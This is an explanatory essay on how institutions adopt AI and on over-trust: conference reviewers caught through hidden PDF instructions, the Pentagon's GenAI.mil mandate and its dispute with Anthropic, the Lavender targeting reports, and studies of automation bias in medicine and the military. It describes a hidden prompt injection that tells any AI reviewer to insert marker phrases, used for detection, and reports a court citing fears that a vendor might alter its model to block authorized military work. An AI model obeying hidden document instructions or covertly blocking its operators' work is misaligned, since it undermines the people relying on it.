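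*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how a conference checked whether reviewers who had agreed not to use AI were using it anyway. The organizers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, invisible to a human reader, that told any AI system to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer who followed the ban had almost no chance of including both by accident. The check identified 506 reviewers who had broken the agreement, in 795 reviews. Those were about 1 percent of all reviews at the conference, but the share among reviews under the ban must have been higher, because the total also includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI.

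Even that figure is a minimum, because the trick caught only reviewers who gave the whole PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into their review, and news of it got out early in the review period. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers it had caught. These reviewers could have asked for the policy that allowed some AI use, so none of them had been forced into secrecy by a rule they strongly opposed.

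ICML came close to properly testing the effect of a ban by running a ban and a more permissive policy side by side. But reviewers partly chose their own policy, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A hospital or a government office could assign the policies to similar departments at random. It could then slip human-written and AI-written documents with known errors into the review pile and count how many errors each department's reviewers caught. Those counts would replace the invented 80 and 30 percent with real figures.

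## How the US military went from a pause to an order to use AI

In a memo dated September 29, 2023, the Space Force told its members to stop using tools like ChatGPT on government computers. The Air Force later ran an AI trial that reached hundreds of thousands of people. On December 9, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone in the department to use AI every day. The department has not told the public how often its AI tools make mistakes.

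### The pause and the pilot

Lisa Costa, the Space Force's chief technology and innovation officer, wrote in the memo that the ban was "due to data aggregation risks", according to *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Aggregation is a risk because harmless details can reveal a secret when combined. One person might ask a chatbot to tidy up a travel schedule, and another might ask it to draft an order for spare parts. Neither document is classified, but a company that holds both could work out that a unit is about to deploy. Costa still expected to bring the tools back, and predicted that generative AI would "undoubtedly revolutionize our workforce".

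Only the Space Force went from a ban to a mandate. According to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), Pentagon leaders urged staff in 2023 not to join calls for a pause on generative AI, because they thought a halt could let adversaries get ahead. That August they set up Task Force Lima to study where the department could use generative AI safely. The task force issued some early guidance, and in late 2024 the department announced plans to close it. Most of the military therefore had scattered experiments with AI, rather than a ban, before the mandate.

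The largest experiment was NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the Air Force released in June 2024 and named after the military's unclassified network. Space Force members could sign up too, a little over eight months after Costa's memo. Air Force leaders wanted a secure tool to keep troops from putting sensitive data into unauthorized ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. Chaillan, the former Air Force software chief, had warned about this hidden use. More than 80,000 people tried NIPRGPT in its first three months, and 700,000 across the department had used it by the time it closed.

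The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the chatbot, called it an experiment and listed what it planned to measure, including computing efficiency, use of resources and security compliance. The list didn't mention accuracy, but it ended in "etc.", so it wasn't complete.

In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks over concerns about cybersecurity and data. Gabriel Chiulli, a technology chief at the Army's cloud computing agency, said the Army was moving from experiments to everyday use and wanted guardrails first, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The Army had built its own chatbot, CamoGPT, so the block was not a ban on AI. It's hard to tell how much of the Army's objection was about security and how much about whose chatbot soldiers would use.

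### "I want YOU to use AI"

On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini as its first tool. Staff who logged in that day saw a pop-up with the message "I want YOU to use AI." A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in his office wondered if someone had hacked their computers. Hegseth then wrote in a memo to the whole force that "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day."

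GenAI.mil addressed the data security problem behind the 2023 pause. The Pentagon certified it for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, so staff no longer had to choose between using a public chatbot and having none.

It had done less to prepare the users. In the first ten days or so, staff told DefenseScoop that they had received no formal training or comprehensive guide, only a rule against uploading personal data. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the platform until someone told him which tasks it was for. A defense official raised the concern that, by default, Gemini seemed to draw on stored copies of web pages, while the military's earlier chatbots relied on documents that users had chosen. Users could turn this off, but the official doubted that a beginner would know to look for the setting. Google pointed to a document about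 how it selects its material but didn't answer specific questions.

Others were pleased. An infantry corporal who used the platform to write standard operating procedures for his company said it covered things he hadn't thought of, but that users had to check its facts. A reservist got usable 60-day training plans, though they lacked the military's own terminology. Some staff asked who would be to blame if someone got hurt because of an AI mistake in a rifle range safety worksheet. Most of these people spoke anonymously. They were not a representative sample, so the interviews can't show how common each view was.

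The launch also ended the NIPRGPT experiment early. The Air Force had planned to run the chatbot into 2026, but instead it gave users three weeks to move their work and no tool for exporting it, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. Users lost access to their old chats. An Air Force spokesperson said data from the pilot had informed the department's plans for GenAI.mil, but the Air Force hasn't said clearly what happened to the chats. If it kept them, it could still have experts check a sample of the chatbot's answers.

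### How many people use it

Pentagon officials have described GenAI.mil's success mainly by counting users, and the counts measure different things.

| Reported in | People | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 80,000 | Those who had tried NIPRGPT in its first three months |
| December 2025 | 700,000 | Everyone who had ever used NIPRGPT |
| February 2026 | Over 1 million | Unique users of GenAI.mil |
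| June 2026 | 1.5 million | Personnel using AI tools |
| July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Users of GenAI.mil |
| September 2026 | 1.7 million | Everyone who had ever used GenAI.mil |
| September 2026 | About 500,000 | Those who seemed to use generative AI nearly every day |
| September 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in a single week |

The June figure came from Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) called the people counted "daily users". That is almost certainly wrong, because three months later one of Michael's deputies told a conference that only about half a million people used generative AI daily, as Harper reported. The total barely changed between the July count in Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) and late September. Either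 most of the interested staff had already tried the platform or officials were repeating an old number, and the higher weekly count suggests the latter.

Michael's starting point is also doubtful. According to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026), he said 80,000 personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025. His deputy gave the same number for all generative AI at the start of President Trump's second term, almost a year earlier. Neither figure includes the 700,000 people who had used NIPRGPT by the end of 2025. By September 2026, use had grown about 21-fold from a baseline of 80,000, but less than two and a half times from a baseline of 700,000.

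Officials and reporters also disagree about how many people could use the platform. Some put the department's staff at 3 million and others at 3.5 million, so the 1.7 million who had tried it were 57 or 49 percent of the staff. If the 500,000 figure is right, 14 to 17 percent were following Hegseth's order to use AI every day.

### What the department has published about quality

The Pentagon had disclosed no error rates, accuracy measures or internal assessment of GenAI.mil's output by June 2026, The Next Web reported. The officials Harper quoted in September gave new user counts but no error rates. The department may have run tests without releasing the results, but staff can't use results they haven't seen when deciding how far to trust a summary.

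Officials have offered examples of success instead. Michael said that AI could cut the work on a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write one such report and called it their best in five years. Rogelberg notes that Glassman didn't name the report, so nobody outside can judge it. Michael's figure also doesn't show how much of the five hours goes to checking. Part of the old 200 hours presumably went to finding the right numbers, and a reviewer who didn't do that work may not notice a wrong one.

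The department does some testing before it releases a tool. It announced in February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, and the tool went live on August 31 after the months of security testing that Tucker described. But security tests are meant to show whether data is safe, so a chatbot could pass all of them and still get a regulation wrong.

Many of the known uses are low-risk paperwork, such as job descriptions and meeting notes, which a supervisor can correct. But the uses are spreading. In less than five weeks, staff built more than 100,000 AI agents, programs that carry out several steps with little supervision, and some of them analyze operational data or review images. The Pentagon also plans to put the leading commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks, where outsiders would be even less likely to hear about mistakes.

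### Why caution became a mandate

Fear of rivals is the reason officials give most often. The White House's AI plan calls on the United States to "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Graham reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls to slow AI development by saying "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". As the ban inequality predicts, officials who expect blame for falling behind have less reason to keep a ban. But Pentagon leaders were already worried about rivals when the Space Force paused in 2023, so this fear can't explain the timing on its own. It's also a better argument for using AI in intelligence or cyber defense than for using it to write job descriptions.

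Three things had changed by the end of 2025. The first was demand. NIPRGPT had shown that hundreds of thousands of people would try a chatbot if allowed, and some staff told DefenseScoop that colleagues had already been using commercial chatbots for award packages and performance reviews. This was good evidence that people wanted chatbots, which gave leaders reason to provide a safe one, but it wasn't evidence that chatbots did the work well.

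AI companies had also made their products easy to buy. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google and other companies agreed to offer federal agencies discounts that year. Some AI companies had complained that the Air Force was wasting money on its own chatbot when it could buy theirs. Companies that offer discounts may hope that agencies will build their work around the products and find it hard to switch.

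Finally, the department's new leaders set a target that was easy to count. Hegseth asked everyone to use AI daily, so the number of users became the measure of success. Michael blamed the slow start on confusion about where to find the tool and what the rules were, and added that "we just blew through that". The Pentagon then circulated case studies of how staff were using the platform. An accuracy target would have required someone to define a correct answer for each kind of task, and the results might have been embarrassing.

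The leaders faced no penalty for skipping that work. The department is exempt from the government's AI inventories, and no opposing side checks its memos, as one would in court. Yet an evaluation would take relatively little staff time. If staff checked 50 AI-drafted reports to Congress line by line, at 40 hours each, they would spend 2,000 hours, about as many as Michael's figures imply the department saves by using AI on ten reports.

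No one can say how much each of these pressures mattered, because they all arrived within about a year and there is no comparable case. Demand and cheap supply alone could have led to a voluntary platform with training. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that earlier AI programs had felt more optional, which suggests the compulsion came mainly from the new leaders.

### The ban on Anthropic's products

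While the Pentagon was telling staff to use AI, it banned Anthropic's products over the terms of a contract, not over errors or leaked data.

The department had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and its security agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. In fall 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department insisted on a clause allowing "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing three other AI companies to accept the same terms.

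The Pentagon argued that it could not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not decisions in an operation. He had also told the department that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, so the company was asking its customer to trust the product less for that purpose. The Pentagon held that a customer with its own lawyers and commanders should make that judgment. It could object to the restriction without intending to use Claude that way.

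On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which could force it to supply Claude to meet a national need. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

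That deadline fell on September 2, and the department missed it. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in March the military was still using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran, and that officials expected to need more than a month just to start replacing them. On September 11 they were aiming to move all classified work off Anthropic's products by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department had stopped using Claude. Analysts had relied on Claude to study intelligence data through Maven, a larger military system, which had to switch to other models. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026)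 noted that nobody explained the delay. Although the department runs its own networks, it needed about seven months to remove an AI model that it had built into other software.

#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, as Parloff explained in Lawfare, and the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March, though at first her ruling applied only while the case continued. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

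Lin's final ruling, on August 27, went much further. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied the company a fair process. The government based its whole case on a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and that the department kept negotiating with the company afterwards.

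On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the military considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At a hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had also stressed that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a weak reason for banning only Claude, since it applies equally to the Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok models on GenAI.mil. Distrust of Anthropic is the stronger reason. Lin found no evidence that the company would sabotage its product, while the appeals court gave the department more room to act on its fear.

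Both rulings can stand for now. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. But she rejected Hegseth's broader order that defense contractors do no business with Anthropic. On October 13 the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing.

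### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Errors do far more harm when the military uses AI to choose whom to attack. The best-known reporting on this is about Israel's war in Gaza and a system called Lavender, which is not generative AI. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and had marked as many as 37,000. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

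According to these officers, the army checked by hand a sample of several hundred of the people Lavender had marked early in the war, found that about 90 percent were marked correctly, and then approved wide use of the system. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly. Confirming that a target was male would catch very few of these mistakes, since a man with no link to a militant group would pass the check.

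The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because they have no access to the system or its records. The officers described what they did under pressure, while the army described its rules, which analysts may not have followed. Even if analysts broke the rules, the two accounts would still conflict over what the software does.

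If the officers are right, the army had the kind of accuracy figure that the Pentagon has never published for GenAI.mil, and used it to justify relying on the system. A 90 percent success rate might be acceptable for sorting files that an analyst will read closely, but it can't justify a 20-second check before a strike, because people the system has wrongly marked depend on that check for their lives.

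## How people come to over-trust a tool, and stop trusting it

An officer who approves a strike after a 20-second check may trust the software too much, or he may be following orders to hurry. Training might correct misplaced trust, but it can't change the orders. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley set out the standard terms for how people rely on automation. *Use* means choosing to switch an automated aid on or off. *Misuse* means relying on it too much, so that people monitor it poorly or accept its bad decisions. *Disuse* means relying on it too little.

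The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied too much on an automated navigation system. When it malfunctioned, nobody stepped in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

*Abuse* happens when designers and managers automate a task without giving enough thought to how well people will perform alongside the machine. The operator's job then tends to become a by-product of the automation, and Parasuraman and Riley warned that abuse can lead to misuse and disuse.

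Lavender may be a case of abuse. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think that early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. Their more general point doesn't depend on who is right about Lavender. If an organisation tells soldiers, through its standard procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the mistake is the organisation's, even if every soldier is thinking clearly.

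People rely on trust because they can't fully understand a complicated system. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) argues that people respond to technology socially, so trust guides how much they rely on a machine, as it does with a colleague. To match how reliable the tool is, that trust has to vary from task to task. A doctor who trusts a chatbot equally with letters and drug doses will either waste time rereading letters or miss errors in doses.

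### Why people check a good tool less

A reviewer whose tool is right 98 percent of the time meets, on average, one error in every 50 items. If she needs two minutes to check each item, she works for about 100 minutes to find one mistake, and that time grows as the tool becomes more accurate.

| Tool's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 items | Items checked per error found | Checking time per error found |
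|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 100 | 10 | 20 minutes |
| 98 percent | 20 | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99.8 percent | 2 | 500 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

The table assumes she catches every error she looks at. More realistically, let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the chance that a check catches an error, *L* the time an uncaught error costs, and *t* the time a check takes. Checking is worth the effort if

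*e × c × L > t*

With an error rate of 2 percent, an 80 percent chance of catching an error and two minutes per check, *L* has to exceed 125 minutes for a check to be worthwhile. Few errors in meeting notes waste two hours of anyone's time, so it makes sense to skip most of those checks. A wrong dose does far more harm, but mostly to the patient, while the busy doctor saves two minutes by skipping the check.

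A more accurate tool can therefore leave an office with as many uncaught errors as before. With a 90 percent accurate tool, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors misses 20 in every 1,000 items. If the office switches to a 98 percent accurate tool and she stops checking, 20 errors still get through, although the office saves her time.

Many people check a tool's output less carefully when errors are rare, though few calculate the odds. If a tool is 98 percent accurate, there is a 36 percent chance that the 50 items a reviewer checks will contain no errors, and it is hard to stay alert for errors that don't appear. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. That comparison can't separate the effects of high accuracy and consistency, so an unbroken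 run of good answers may cause much of the harm.

People also defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education. A doctor, for example, may need another scan to check a questionable diagnosis.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem the tool didn't flag.

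The best-known experiment on errors of commission in medicine is Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

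| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. But the table compares readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, not to unaided readings, so part of each gap may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists. The experiment used no real AI system, no patient depended on the results, and Sánchez notes that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

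*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment, tested nine readers on 20 brain scans with and without AI, which raised some false alarms. In 30 readings of scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers called 19 normal without AI and only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected these readers better than it protected those in Dratsch's study, though with so few readers the difference could be chance.

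#### Doctors and faulty chatbot advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in which training in AI didn't prevent doctors from over-trusting a chatbot. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. In the summer of 2025, they each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three cases. About 70 percent of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

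Doctors given sound suggestions averaged 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases. Those given the faulty set averaged 73.3 percent and were right in 76.1 percent. Since half of the faulty set was sound, the drop on the cases with errors was probably about twice the average drop. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the faulty set left doctors worse off than no advice would have. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped a good deal even though it didn't prevent the drop.

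The 2026 medical education review describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI suggestions helped greatly, but wrong ones reduced accuracy to well below what people achieved alone. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study of rare blood diseases, a chatbot's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased answers removed much of the improvement.

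Some over-trust in AI tools has little to do with their being machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, believing it came from either an AI system or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally. A hospital that replaced its chatbot with a confident but mistaken colleague might see similar errors, though the colleague would advise far fewer doctors.

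### Missing what the tool does not flag

Errors of omission are harder to study because the experimenter has to wait for people to miss something. Sánchez reports on a small study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI had missed, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI. The researchers had deliberately filled the test with AI errors, so this result is also better evidence that AI can lead readers to miss cancers than of how often it does.

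A reader can look at a false alarm and reject it. But "check the AI's output" is poor advice when the AI misses a cancer, because the image is unmarked and the reader has to search it as if the AI weren't there.

A good enough AI can still improve the overall result. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, also in Sánchez's review, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Their reading workload fell by 44 percent. They may well have missed some cancers because of the AI, but they found more overall. An institution needs a trial like this on its own task to know whether the AI helps more than it harms.

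### Whether knowing about AI helps

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a simple military task. Participants judged from features such as the tail whether an airplane belonged to their own side or an enemy. They practiced five times with feedback, then made ten identifications of partly hidden airplanes, with seven or ten seconds for each.

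After answering, most participants received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their minds. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. In some rounds participants received no advice.

Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among those with middling scores and fell to 16 percent among those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

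The curve measures how often people changed their answers, not how often the change was a mistake. A person who ignored all advice would look well protected against automation bias, even while rejecting good corrections. There is some evidence that the most knowledgeable people were more discerning, because among those who had done badly in practice, people who knew more about AI made better use of its corrections. But very few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions on AI correctly. The survey also dates from 2022. Many people have used a chatbot since then, and more of them may now know just enough about AI to be overconfident.

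#### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the airplane to check the advice. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

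Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the difference, but say they can't prove it. Cadets were better at the task before they got any advice, getting 77 percent right in practice compared with the public's 52 percent. People who are sure of an answer can resist bad advice without knowing anything about AI. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public.

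The paper probably greatly overstates how often participants rejected correct AI advice. It reports a rate of about 45 percent of rounds for both groups, which would make under-trust much more common than over-trust. But the number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct answer, and keeping that answer isn't a rejection of the advice.

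These results are only mildly reassuring for GenAI.mil, because the cadets could check three visible features against a diagram, and a staff officer reading an AI summary of 200 pages of material has no such guide.

### Whether people lose the skill

Over-trust would do more lasting harm if people who rely on a tool became worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

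In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) calls the findings important but points out several weaknesses. The two groups of patients differed, for example in the share of women, and adjusting for known differences may not have removed them all. It isn't clear how patients ended up in the group without AI. The study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Detection was low throughout, at 25.7 percent overall against an American target of 35 percent, so the results may not apply to doctors who find more adenomas. The average number of adenomas found per patient also fell, but the drop could be due to chance.

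Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |
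| Inexperienced | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group had lost or gained skill once the AI was gone. Inexperienced doctors found more with the AI, but the benefit didn't last. An editorial on a separate study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, reached an even more optimistic conclusion.

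The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower after the AI was introduced, with a plausible range of 11 to 47 percent lower. Among experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds were 7 percent lower, with a range from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. A modest drop in detection would fit both studies. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest growths, where an earlier trial found much of the AI's benefit and where a loss of attention might show first. The AI never helped the experienced Norwegian doctors find more, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything.

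The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. A doctor who expects to have AI again tomorrow may look less carefully today, and may become careful again once it is gone for good. If so, the Polish study found a change in habit more than a loss of skill. That change would still matter to patients examined on days without AI.

### Why people abandon a tool that beats them

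People can also stop trusting a tool too soon. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes experiments in which people made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and were paid for accuracy. Participants who first watched a statistical model make forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They forgave similar mistakes by people more easily.

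Giving up on a tool after one mistake is usually an error. Suppose a doctor has seen a tool get 49 of 50 scans right, and it gets the next one wrong. Its record is now 49 out of 51, or 96 percent. If she gets 90 percent right on her own, she should keep using it. She should reconsider only if the mistake reveals a weakness, such as a type of scan the tool can't read, and then she should stop using it for that type. Someone who expected a machine to be perfect will be much more shocked by one mistake than its record justifies.

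In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

Medical Economics reports that roughly 75 percent of studies on aversion to algorithms have found it, most strongly among highly trained experts. But *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Its participants hadn't watched the algorithm fail, which may explain the difference. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the preference depended on the adviser's training. People followed a well-trained human more often than a well-trained AI, but a half-trained AI more often than a half-trained human.

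Doctors may have under-trusted GPT-4 in a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases. Sánchez reports that those with the chatbot scored 76 percent, those without it 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone 92 percent. The difference between the two groups of doctors could be chance. The doctors with the chatbot may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may just have written poor prompts, but the trial didn't measure which. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, notes that a later trial of GPT-4 did find a modest improvement, so the failure to benefit isn't inevitable.

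The Goh and Pakistani trials make it hard to give doctors a simple rule. Telling doctors to trust the chatbot more would probably have helped those in Goh's trial and hurt those in the Pakistani trial who received faulty advice. The US Army's research laboratory had already noted in Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues' *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001) that operators often rely too little on automated aids and often too much.

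### What helps

Having AI systems explain their answers is a popular remedy for over-trust, but the evidence for it is weak. The 2026 medical education review found that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong answers more. In theory, people should be able to spot bad reasons, but a chatbot can produce a fluent reason for a false diagnosis as easily as for a true one. In the blood disease study, having the chatbot reason further didn't undo the harm from its biased answers either.

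Dratsch suggested other remedies to RSNA, the radiologists' society. Systems could show how probable each answer is, hospitals could teach users how the system reasons, and users could be made to feel accountable for their own decisions. His experiment tested none of these. Displayed probabilities would help only if they were accurate, because labeling a wrong answer 95 percent probable would make it more persuasive.

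The better-supported remedy is to make people think before they see the answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this in an online experiment where people chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that wants happy users has a reason not to build them.

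Making a decision before seeing the AI's assessment doesn't guarantee that the final judgment is independent. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, trainee radiologists graded mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. They sometimes changed a grade because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A trainee can therefore become more confident in a grade without looking at the image again. Recording both grades still lets a supervisor see how often the AI changed a trainee's mind and whether those changes were correct.

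Deciding first also takes time, and it could make aversion worse, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it. It is still reasonable where accepting a bad suggestion is dangerous and a full human reading is practical, but it makes little sense for routine paperwork.

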